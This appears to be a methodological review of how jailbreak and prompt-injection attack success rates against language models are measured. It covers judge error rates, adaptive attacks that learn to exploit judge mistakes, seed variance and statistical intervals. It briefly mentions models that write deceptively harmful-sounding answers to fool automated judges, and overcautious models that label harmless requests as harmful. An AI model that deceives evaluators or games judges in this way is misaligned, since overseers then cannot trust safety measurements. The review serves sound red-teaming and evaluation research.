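Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from either system, but it makes different mistakes. Its TPR and FPR must be 76% and 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The expected scores are then

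- First system: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- Second system: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

A reader would conclude that the second system is less safe. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the truth by solving for a:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which gives 0.5 for both systems. Knowing only that the judge is 80% accurate wouldn't help.

Such differences can reverse a ranking. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave one attack an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Errors can also vary by attack. *MetaBreak* (2025) reports that its judge made more false negatives than false positives on the paper's own attack, while the balance of errors on rival attacks suggested that their scores were too high. These findings favor the paper's attack, so an independent count would be more convincing.

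A single margin of error can't describe a judge's accuracy, because the error in the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the true rate. *ATTCK-R* (2026) estimates that its judge wrongly flags 12% of failures and misses 15% of successes, and gives an expected error of about 2.5 percentage points in the ASR. At those rates, the expected error is 12 − 27a points, where a is the true success rate as a fraction. It stays within 2.5 points only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. A perfectly safe system would have a measured ASR of about 12%.

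### False successes accumulate

More attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If every attempt fails and the judge independently mislabels each one as a success with probability f, the share of goals with at least one false success after N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

| Attempts per goal | f = 0.1% | f = 0.5% | f = 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 21% |
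| 50 | 5% | 22% | 69% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If a judge wrongly marks one in 200 failed attempts as a success, it would report a success rate of about 63% after 200 attempts per goal, even if every attempt failed. Missed successes become less of a problem as the budget grows, because the attack continues and the judge may recognise the next success, whereas a false success usually ends the attack on that goal.

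These errors can hide an adaptation gain as well as create one. Suppose an adaptive attack truly breaks 60% of the goals in 200 attempts and its budget-matched control breaks 40%. If the judge never misses a success but f is 0.5%, about 63% of the unbroken goals also count as broken. The measured rates are 85% and 78%, so the measured gain is 7 points instead of 20.

The table assumes that f is the same for every response, which is unlikely. In a sample of 600 responses, mostly to jailbreaks of earlier models, FAR.AI's automated evaluation wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At that rate, ten plain attempts at each of 360 requests should have produced about 75 false successes per model. The evaluation counted only one success for Gemini 3.1 Pro, far fewer than expected even allowing for the requests that a filter blocked. Plain refusals are presumably easier to judge than the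 evasive or half-compliant answers that jailbreaks often produce, so an error rate measured on one kind of response may be badly wrong for another.

The leaderboard's main measure is less vulnerable to false positives because, with one attempt at each request, a 2.3% error rate can't raise a jailbreak to the 75% threshold.

Biroli's human audit shows how much the choice of judge can matter in a Best-of-N test. The Granite judge flagged 4.4% of responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as harmful, while the HarmBench judge flagged 0.3% of the same responses. Only 14% of the responses that Granite flagged were actually harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge. On the 20 hardest goals, Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses, enough to produce a false success on half of those goals within 50 attempts.

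The HarmBench judge's higher precision doesn't make its overall rate more accurate. Biroli also checked 96 responses that both judges had passed as safe and found that three were harmful. If the same share of the roughly 3.8 million responses that both judges passed were harmful, the judges would have missed about 120,000, around four times as many as they found together. Around 3.7% of all responses would then be harmful, which is close to Granite's 4.4%, even though six in seven of the responses Granite flagged were not harmful. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three responses, but it shows that a judge's false positives and false negatives can cancel out and leave a plausible total.

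### Attacks that learn from the judge

An attacker who uses the judge's verdicts as feedback keeps whatever raises the score, including inputs that the judge wrongly counts as successes. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) calls this inevitable when the judge produces many false positives. A budget-matched control doesn't remove the problem, because the fixed attack triggers the judge's mistakes by chance, while the adaptive attack can learn to repeat them. This may partly explain why Hu and colleagues' adaptation gain shrank under a different judge.

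*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench goals. People rated only 1,437 of the responses (22%) as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful.

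They also studied GCG-REINFORCE, a version of gradient search guided by a judge's verdicts. On responses this attack produced from Llama-3.1-8B, a separate judge, JailJudge, scored 0.48 at telling harmful responses from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 on responses from ordinary GCG. Human raters also found the flagged responses no more harmful as the attacks went on. The attacks may still have made progress by getting past refusals more often.

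The "coin flip" in the title refers to the accuracy of four judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The sample contained only responses that another judge had already flagged, so it left out most of the plain refusals that judges get right. The result shows that judges are poor at classifying doubtful cases, where a long attack's apparent successes come from, but not that they are wrong about half of all responses.

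Multiplying the ASR by the share of real successes is also too harsh when a goal has several flagged responses. If a flagged response is harmful with probability q, the chance that at least one of K is harmful is

1 − (1 − q)^K.

With q = 22%, the formula gives 22% for one flagged response and 71% for five. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* corrects its results this way, and its attack still beats the method it builds on. But the formula gives too high a rate if the judge repeats the same mistake on a goal. In Biroli's audit, responses that only Granite flagged were harmful 12% of the time on most goals but 2% of the time on the 20 hardest.

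### Checking the judge

The final judge should differ from the one that guides the attack, and a second copy trained in the same way may not differ enough. On Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues compared choosing the best response with the final judge and choosing it with the separate scoring model. The ASR was only modestly lower with the scoring model. But Huang and colleagues had trained both models in the same way on similar data, so the two probably make many of the same mistakes.

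Adding more judges has a similar weakness. Schwinn and colleagues found several goals on which nearly all their judges agreed but were mostly wrong. Agreement between Biroli's two judges was more reliable, and 88% of the responses that both flagged were harmful. But both flagged only about 15% of the harmful responses that at least one of them caught, so requiring agreement would discard most of the real successes.

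People can check every flagged success, as Hughes and colleagues did, which is practical because successes are usually a small share of the responses. If a person overrules the judge, the attack on that goal should resume. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal because the judge may be wrong about some of them. People should also check a sample of the apparent failures to estimate how many successes the judge misses.

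Human labels contain errors too. FAR.AI's reviewers blindly reviewed 84 responses a second time because the automated evaluation and the first human label disagreed, and they reversed 18 of the human labels. The first labels included five successful jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, and the reviewers rejected all five.

Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack. FAR.AI reports them by target and by subject, and the differences are large. The automated evaluation missed 33% of real successes in biology but 11% in cybersecurity. False positives were most common in chemistry, at 7.6%.

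Judging whether an attack succeeded is easier when it has to make an agent do something, because a log records what the agent did. In a blind check of 100 runs for *SynChain* (2026), people agreed with the judge on 96. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports agreement of 94% and 98% for its two judges. In every disagreement in these audits, the judge had counted a failed attack as a success, so even these ASRs are probably slightly too high.

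### Goals that are not really harmful

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate is misleading if the benchmark's requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 subjects, intending them to break the usage policies of large AI providers. In some subjects, 80% to 94% of the requests succeeded without a jailbreak. One request under "adult content" is for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids.

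Chu and colleagues reported an ASR above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests about political activities, and treated it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in this category with the policy probably in force at the time. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly not break it for two, and that the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign emails, and a model can say yes without writing any. A high success rate for plain requests can mean that a model is unsafe, but testers should first reread the requests to check that answering them would break the policy.

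FAR.AI took more care over its 360 requests. Half state a harmful purpose openly, and the other half are technical. Two specialists rated each technical request on whether it made scientific sense, how harmful it was beyond legitimate uses, and whether someone could reword it to sound innocent. The last criterion matters because a stated purpose can make an ordinary question look dangerous. For example, a request for help getting a gun to attack a crowd is an ordinary question about getting a gun if the purpose is removed.

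The specialists disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with industrial and educational uses. FAR.AI also asked each target model whether the requests were harmful, and the models classified nearly all of them as harmful. This helps show that a later successful attack gets past a safeguard, since the model would otherwise have refused. It is weaker evidence that the requests are dangerous, because an overcautious model would also classify harmless requests as harmful, and FAR.AI counted a refusal to classify a request as a "harmful" answer.

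### Answers that give no useful help

Researchers also disagree about how much help an answer must give to count as a success. Schwinn and colleagues count partial compliance, and they also count unworkable instructions when the model was evidently trying to comply. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) likewise groups partial successes with full ones. FAR.AI requires an answer to be relevant, to be specific enough to act on, and to contain at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. The same response could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in another, even if neither judge made a mistake.

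The stricter definition can reverse a comparison between attacks. Suppose one attack gets past refusals on 80% of goals but garbles the requests so badly that only 25% of the answers are useful. Another gets past refusals on 50% of goals, and 60% of its answers are useful. The first attack has the higher success rate if any compliance counts (80% to 50%), but the lower one if the answer has to be useful (20% to 30%).

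Nikolić and colleagues (2025) use the term "jailbreak tax" for the drop in answer quality that a jailbreak causes. The *AI Security Leaderboard* cites newer research indicating that this tax disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it for protection. The leaderboard doesn't test whether the answers are accurate or would help someone cause harm. Its human labellers were experienced red-teamers rather than weapons specialists, and they checked only whether an answer was detailed enough for a specialist to assess.

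A model may even give a false answer on purpose. Schwinn and colleagues cite research in which models wrote deceptive answers that sounded harmful and fooled automated judges. A test can therefore record a successful jailbreak when the answer's false details would make an attempt at harm fail. Someone who knows the subject has to check those details, which is slow and, for the most dangerous subjects, hard to do safely.

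## How can a real gain be told from noise?

Two tests with matching estimands and an accurate judge will still give slightly different ASRs because chance affects both results, so an adaptation gain of a few points may be due to chance alone. Statistical methods estimate how large these chance differences tend to be, so a tester can compare them with the gain. Neither these methods nor adding more goals can correct a judge's bias.

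### Where the variation comes from

Chance enters an attack test in five main ways:

- The choice of goals. A benchmark holds a small share of the requests an attacker might make, and another list would give another ASR.
- The target's sampling. The same input can draw a refusal once and an answer the next time.
- The attacker's seed, which is the starting value for its random choices. A different seed can send the whole search down another path.
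- The judge, which may give different verdicts on the same response.
- Changes to a hosted model. A provider can update the model or its filters halfway through a test.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured several sources of noise. They ran a genetic search three times, with different seeds, on 100 JailbreakBench goals against Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. In a statistical model fitted to these runs and to runs against seven defences, differences between goals accounted for 69% of the variance in success. Two runs of the same attack had an average correlation of 0.62, so at a 74% success rate they disagreed on about 15 goals in 100. When they sent the judge the same prompt twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time.

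Setting the target to always choose its most probable next token doesn't remove the noise. Alotaibi and Ahmed re-sent 700 prompts under this setting, and 6.3% of the responses changed because tiny differences in the arithmetic decided near-ties between tokens. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing a model's randomness to get cleaner scores, since this changes the model under test. It can also push the success rates for individual goals towards 0% or 100%, which in one of Miller's examples triples the variance among those rates.

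Changes to a hosted model are harder to measure because the provider may not announce them. A tester can request a fixed, dated version where one exists, and alternate between the adaptive attack and its control so that an update affects both. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. For an attack, this would mean running the control at the start and again at the end. Any difference between the two control runs comes from chance or from a change in the target, so a gain of similar size isn't convincing evidence that the adaptive attack works better than the control.

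### An interval for a nine-point gain

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of questions. On this view, an ASR of a, measured on m goals, has a standard error of

√[a(1 − a)/m].

The true rate should lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate in about 95% of such experiments.

In one of the budget-matched comparisons by Hu and colleagues, the control broke 77% of 200 goals and the adaptive attack 86%. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the gain would be

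√[(0.77 × 0.23)/200 + (0.86 × 0.14)/200] ≈ 0.039.

The gain is then 9 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 17. Revising probably helped, but the data are consistent with a benefit anywhere from negligible to nearly twice the measured size.

This interval accounts for randomness in each goal's run, provided each goal gets separate random draws. It doesn't account for anything that affects all 200 goals together, such as a shared seed or an update to the target, so including that variation would widen it.

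The interval would be narrower for a tester who cares only about these 200 goals, because the only uncertainty left would be how much the result might change in a rerun on the same list. For Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack on an undefended model, one run over 100 goals has a standard error of about 2.7 points if only those goals matter, and about 4.4 points if they stand for a wider population, as they do in most claims about safety.

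### Attempts, runs and goals

Hu and colleagues' adaptive attack made 24,000 attempts in that comparison, 120 on each of 200 goals. Treating these attempts as independent would make the standard error about eleven times too small, because each attempt in an adaptive run depends on the ones before it. An early hint may improve everything that follows, and an early mistake may waste the rest of the budget. Each run of 120 attempts therefore gives one independent result for its goal. The unit of analysis is the run, or the goal if each goal has only one run.

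If the attacker carries lessons from one goal to the next, even the results for different goals aren't independent, so the tester has to repeat the whole series. In the study of attack scheduling described earlier, the success rate of one learning method varied by up to 8 points across five sequences of goals.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend reporting how results vary across complete runs, though they didn't repeat their own experiment. On 50 goals, a rewriting attack beat a fictional-scenario attack 64% to 32%. When they gave rewriting one search instead of five and the other attack five responses instead of one, rewriting lost 16% to 66%. They decline to call these differences statistically significant. But the unpaired confidence intervals for the differences are about 13 to 51 points in rewriting's favor in the first comparison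 and 33 to 67 points against it in the second, so the choice of goals alone is unlikely to explain the results, and 50 goals can be enough to detect differences this large.

Repeated runs on a goal, or several versions of its wording, give correlated results. With k results per goal and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance is larger than for the same number of independent results by a factor of

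1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give an interval of 69% to 79% for their 74% success rate, which would be right for 300 independent attempts, but they ran three attempts on each of 100 goals. With a correlation of ρ = 0.62 between attempts on the same goal, the variance is 2.24 times as large, and the interval widens to about 67% to 81%. Counting prompts can overstate the sample size in the same way. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 176 prompts, made up of four versions of each of 44 harmful tasks. If results on versions of the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the prompts would be worth about 70 independent ones.

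Miller found that accounting for such clusters can more than triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so their intervals should be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does the calculations for clustered and paired results.

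### The repeated-attempt estimator

Suppose a tester makes n attempts at a goal with a fixed attack, c of them succeed, and the tester wants the chance of at least one success in a smaller number of attempts, k. The standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For 3 successes in 100 attempts and k = 10, the estimate is 27.3%. A benchmark's ASR@k is the average of these estimates over its goals.

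The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which used it for the chance that at least one of k computer programs passes its tests. This standard estimate is unbiased when attempts are independent, because any k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over every possible choice of k attempts leaves that expected value unchanged. Substituting the observed success rate, c/n, for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average, because random errors in c/n raise the average estimated failure probability, just as a spread in difficulty does. In the example, this substitution gives 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26.3%.

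*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the attempts must be independent and that n should be fairly large compared with k. Adaptive attacks break the first condition. In the case study by Hu and colleagues, the attacker had no successes in its first 32 attempts at a goal and 11 in the next 32. With n = 64, c = 11 and k = 32, the pass@k formula gives a success rate of over 99.9% for 32 attempts, even though this attacker's first 32 all failed. The formula assumes that the attempts could have come in any order, so it ignores that the later successes depended on the earlier failures.

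For an adaptive attack, the tester should instead run the whole attack several times and record how often it succeeds within k attempts. The formula is still valid for complete runs. If c of n independent runs succeed, it estimates the chance that at least one of k runs would succeed.

Attempts can also be too similar. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent a target the same prompt 100 times for each goal with the target's randomness switched off. They noticed that this was in effect one attempt repeated 100 times, and reran the experiment with randomness on. As a check, they divide the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts. This ratio was typically 0.97 to 1.00 in the rerun. A low ratio doesn't always indicate an error, since a filter may return the same refusal every time.

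### What pairing adds

The control and the adaptive attack were tested on the same 200 goals, and goals that are easy for one tend to be easy for the other. The interval of 1 to 17 points ignores this overlap because it is calculated as if each attack had a separate list of goals. Comparing the attacks goal by goal removes the effect of this shared difficulty. The comparison then depends only on the goals where one attack succeeds and the other fails.

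Let b be the number of goals that only the adaptive attack breaks, and c the number that only the control breaks. The gain is (b − c)/m, with a standard error of

√[b + c − (b − c)²/m] / m.

With rates of 86% and 77% on 200 goals, b − c must be 18, but the rates don't determine b and c separately. The table shows four possible pairs of values.

| Only the adaptive attack breaks | Only the control breaks | 95% interval for the gain | McNemar p-value |
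|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 5.0 to 13.0 points | under 0.001 |
| 24 | 6 | 3.8 to 14.2 points | 0.001 |
| 32 | 14 | 2.5 to 15.5 points | 0.011 |
| 40 | 22 | 1.4 to 16.6 points | 0.03 |

McNemar's test assumes that the two attacks are equally good, so each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Two attacks with unrelated results would disagree on about 61 goals, close to the last row, so pairing would add almost nothing. The more the attacks tend to succeed and fail on the same goals, the more pairing helps.

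Alotaibi and Ahmed used this test on a defence that queries the model with several altered copies of each prompt. The attack succeeded only without the defence in 43 cases and only with it in 15, which gives a p-value of 0.0003. They counted three runs on the same goal as separate pairs, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than this p-value indicates. Averaging the runs for each goal before comparing would avoid the problem.

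If each attack is run several times, a bootstrap can account for variation across both goals and runs. The tester randomly resamples the runs, then the goals, allowing repeats in both, and recalculates the gain. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) did this 10,000 times for attacks found by repeated PAIR searches, using the same resampled items in every condition to keep the comparisons paired. It kept its three attacker models fixed, so the intervals don't include uncertainty from the choice of models. A bootstrap also can't make up for too few runs, since three runs allow only ten different resamples.

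Resampling individual attempts causes a different problem, because it can remove a goal's only success but can never add one to a goal that has none. This probably explains why Zhang, Liu and colleagues report a lopsided interval, from 51% to 70%, for an attack that broke 67% of goals.

### How many goals a test needs

Before running a test, a tester can calculate how many goals it needs. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size δ if it exists, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of goals is then

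m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference on one goal. For two separate lists with success rates near 50%, V is about 0.5, and detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 1,570 goals per arm. For paired goals, V is the share of goals on which the attacks disagree, minus δ².

| Design | Goals needed to detect 5 points | Smallest gain that 200 goals can detect |
|---|---|---|
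| Unpaired | 1,570 per arm | 14 points |
| Paired, attacks disagree on 30% of goals | 930 | 11 points |
| Paired, attacks disagree on 20% | 620 | 9 points |
| Paired, attacks disagree on 10% | 310 | 6 points |

Most jailbreak benchmarks have 100 to 200 goals, so even a paired test will often miss a gain of 5 points. A paper that finds no significant gain with so few goals hasn't shown that revising is useless.

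Repeating the attack on each goal also makes smaller differences detectable. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between two models' underlying success rates. Answering each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The equivalent in a test of adaptive attacks would be ten complete runs per goal. If the tester can write more goals of equal quality, a run on a new goal reduces the uncertainty at least as much as a second run on an old one. But some repeats are still needed to measure how much the results depend on the seed.

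### One lucky seed

*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, January 2026) shows how much the seed can matter. The researchers looked for prompt injections against GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, using Go-Explore, a search program that stores the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. One version of the program treated two situations as the same if the agent had used the same tools. The other, called full-intent, also compared the user's messages. The researchers ran each version from five seeds and counted "findings", episodes that a detector flagged as suspicious.

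The number of findings per run ranged from 0 to 16. The tools-only version averaged 1.8 with a standard deviation of 1.3, and full-intent averaged 4.6 with a standard deviation of 6.0. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly five fewer findings with full-intent to ten more, and neither version consistently found more than the other.

All of full-intent's apparent lead came from one seed, where it produced 16 findings. Its other four runs produced seven in total, an average of 1.75 per run, slightly below the tools-only average. A tester who had used only that one seed would have reported that full-intent found eight times as much as tools-only.

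Bhatt and colleagues used only that same seed for most of their other comparisons. In one, full-intent's findings fell from 16 to 1 when rewards were added, and they concluded that rewards consistently do harm. But a single finding is an ordinary result for full-intent without rewards, so much of the drop may come from an unusually high starting count. Findings are also a noisy measure, since 70% to 90% of them were false positives.

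The paper suggests that averages settled after three or four seeds, but cautions that this rests on a single ordering of five seeds. With a standard deviation of 6, the average of four runs still has a standard error of 3, about two-thirds of the average. The number of seeds a test needs depends on how much its results vary, which the tester has to measure.

### When no attempt succeeds

The standard-error formula fails for very strong defences. If an attack breaks none of 100 goals, a = 0 and the standard error is also zero, which would imply certainty that the attack never works. A bootstrap also gives a standard error of zero, because every resample of 100 failures contains only failures.

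An exact interval, also known as a Clopper-Pearson interval, avoids this. Its two-sided 95% upper limit is the success rate at which 100 failures in a row would have a probability of only 2.5%:

1 − 0.025^(1/100) = 3.6%.

The Wilson interval is an approximation that also works well near 0 and 1. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[a + z²/2m ± z√(a(1 − a)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m),

which gives an upper limit of 3.7% for 0 out of 100. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are close to 0 or 1.

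Researchers disagree about how far to trust the simple formula. Miller recommends it for large tests and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for them, while Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the formula or the bootstrap on lists of fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals (with a uniform prior over rates) came close to 95% throughout. When the questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters came close to 95%.

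For a single rate in the middle of the range, the simple and Wilson intervals are nearly the same. For 77% of 200 goals, the simple interval is 71.2% to 82.8% and the Wilson interval is 70.7% to 82.3%. The difference matters more near zero. For 2 successes in 100, the simple formula gives −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative rates, while Wilson gives 0.6% to 7.0%. Wilson intervals take no more work, so testers of strong defences have little reason to use the simple formula.

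Even a long series of failures on a single goal does not rule out success with more attempts. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success probability is about 0.3% per attempt, the rate at which 1,000 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

The calculation doesn't apply to 1,000 attempts in a single adaptive run, because together they count as one failed run. By the same calculation, one failed run rules out only a per-run success rate above 95%, and ten failed runs would lower that limit to 26%.

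### Choosing the winner

Suppose a tester tries 20 attacks, each with a true ASR of 50%, on 100 goals. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the "best" attack will score about 59%. If the attacks tend to succeed on the same goals, their scores are correlated and the inflation is smaller. With a correlation of 0.6, the highest score is about 56%.

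The same happens when a tester picks the best of several prompts, settings or seeds, or reports the gain at whichever budget makes it largest. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring how unrepresentative a published best result is by dividing the difference between the best and average ASR by the best ASR. This measure is a helpful warning, but noise alone can raise it. The 20 equally effective attacks would score about 0.16.

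The simplest remedy is to choose the attack on one set of goals and measure it on another. The winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so its expected score on the second is the true 50%. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* uses one set of items for the PAIR searches and another for the final test. The second set must not contain reworded copies of goals from the first, because some of the luck would then carry over.

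A tester who makes many comparisons also needs a stricter p-value threshold for each. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0025 for 20. Hu and colleagues made twelve comparisons, so their threshold would be about 0.004. The 9-point gain would not meet that threshold without pairing (p = 0.02), and with pairing would meet it only in the first two rows of the table above.

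The twelve results are more convincing together than individually. If updating the attacker made no difference, each comparison would be equally likely to favour the updated attacker or the control, and all twelve would favour the updated attacker in about one of every 4,096 experiments. The gain is therefore very unlikely to be chance, although its size in any one comparison is uncertain.

Preregistration means publishing the main measure, the sample size and the analysis before seeing the results. It stops a tester from choosing, even unintentionally, whichever analysis looks best. The protection is weaker when the data already exist, as they did for Canale's reanalysis.

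If plans change, the tester should report which results came from the original plan. In the follow-up study of why attackers' methods narrow, Tava had planned to analyse the first 12 attacker updates, then extended the runs to 24 and labelled the later results exploratory. The study had one run per setup, so its bootstrap over 26 goals can't show how the results might vary with another seed.

### Goals that remain unbroken

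When an attack uses up its budget without succeeding, the tester knows that success takes more attempts than the budget allowed, but not how many more. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they use survival analysis to handle it.

The average number of attempts per goal is misleading if it leaves out the unbroken goals. Suppose attack A breaks 40 of 100 goals in an average of 5 attempts. Attack B breaks the same 40 just as quickly, plus another 40 that take an average of 40 attempts. B's average over its successes is 22.5 attempts, so it looks slower than A even though it is just as fast on the goals they both break and breaks twice as many.

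A time-to-first-success curve avoids this by showing the share of goals broken by each attempt. If every unbroken goal received the full budget, the curve is just ASR@N plotted against N. If some attacks stopped early for other reasons, such as a crash or lack of money, the Kaplan-Meier method uses the data they did provide. Let r_j be the number of goals still under attack at attempt j, and d_j the number first broken at that attempt. The estimated share of goals still unbroken after N attempts is

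(1 − d₁/r₁)(1 − d₂/r₂) … (1 − d_N/r_N).

For example, an attack breaks 20 of 100 goals in the first ten attempts. The tester then has money to continue with only 40 of the remaining 80, chosen at random, and breaks ten of them in the next ten attempts. Counting broken goals gives 30%. Kaplan-Meier gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 40%, because the 40 abandoned goals would presumably have been broken at the same rate. If the tester had dropped the goals that looked hardest instead of choosing at random, 40% would be too high.

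This method suits adaptive attacks because it requires the goals to be independent but not the attempts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about the number of responses a model gives before an unsafe one, since that number is still well defined when an attacker revises the prompt along the way.

Talokar and colleagues applied survival analysis to an attacker that tries up to ten strategies on each task, each in a conversation of up to ten turns. Their score is the sum of the share of tasks broken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. An attack that breaks 60% of tasks with its first strategy and no more afterwards scores 6.0, while one that reaches 60% only with its tenth scores 0.6, even though both have the same final ASR. Scores are comparable only if the maximum number of strategies is the same.

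They also use a Cox model, which compares results within the same task to estimate how much a factor such as the attack's language multiplies the chance of success at each step. A single multiplier would summarize adaptation poorly, since an attacker that learns may do no better than its control at first and pull ahead later. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which applies survival analysis to when AI agents end a 20-step task, gives every step its own baseline. A tester could also let the adaptive attack's advantage vary by step.

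Counts of successes by step can also mislead. They can fall even while the attacker is improving, because the remaining goals get fewer and harder. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, and concludes that further refinement brings diminishing returns. That is true of the number of successes. Dividing the successes at each step by the number of goals still under attack corrects for there being fewer goals, but not for their being harder. Comparing the resulting rates with those of a fixed attack on the same goals would show whether refinement helped.

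### What to report

A result that other researchers can check and compare needs at least the following:

- The target's exact version, its safeguards, the dates of the test, and what the attacker could see and knew.
- The definition of success, the judge's version, and its measured error rates.
- The number of goals, where they came from, which ones are versions of each other, and which ones the tester used to develop the attack.
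- The budget per goal, its unit, and the stopping rule.
- ASR at several budgets for the adaptive attack, its budget-matched control and the plain request.
- The number of complete runs, with the result of each.
- The adaptation gain with a 95% interval, paired by goal, and whether that interval covers goals, runs or both.
- An upper limit wherever the success rate is zero.
- The smallest gain that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.
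- How many attacks, settings and seeds the tester tried, how the tester chose those in the final result, and which analyses were planned in advance.
- A table with one row per goal and run, giving the attempt at which the attack first succeeded or the attempt at which it stopped without success.

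## Can tests at small budgets predict success at large ones?

A test can measure ASR only up to the budget its testers used, and an attacker may use a much larger one. Making 1,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench goals takes 159,000 responses from the target and as many verdicts from the judge, but an attacker with one goal needs only 1,000 attempts. The problem also arises in ordinary use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, a service that handles a million queries a day will produce about one harmful answer daily. Evaluators therefore want to use small tests to forecast the results of large ones.

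### The SABER method

Feng and colleagues turned their Beta formula into a forecasting method called SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk). The tester first makes n attempts at each goal and counts the successes, k. The next step is to find the α and β that make those counts most likely. If the success probability p follows a Beta distribution across goals, the chance of k successes in n attempts is

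C(n, k) × B(α + k, β + n − k) / B(α, β).

The tester multiplies these chances across all the goals and uses an optimiser to find the α and β that maximise the product. This product, the likelihood, accounts for chance variation in each goal's observed success rate, k/n. Fitting a Beta curve directly to the observed rates would be simpler, but it would treat each rate as exact, even though a goal with p = 5% has a 60% chance of showing no success in ten attempts.

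The last step is the extrapolation. For large N, the unbroken share of goals is roughly a constant times N^(−α). Dividing its value at N by its value at n removes the constant and leaves

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of the goals in 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.3. The forecast success rate is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%, for 1,000 attempts and about 90% for 10,000.

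An error in α has a larger effect the further the forecast extends. If the data are consistent with values of α from 0.2 to 0.4, the forecast success rate ranges from 75% to 84% at 1,000 attempts and from 84% to 94% at 10,000. Feng and colleagues calculate their confidence interval from the uncertainty in α alone, so it leaves out any error in the measured ASR@n.

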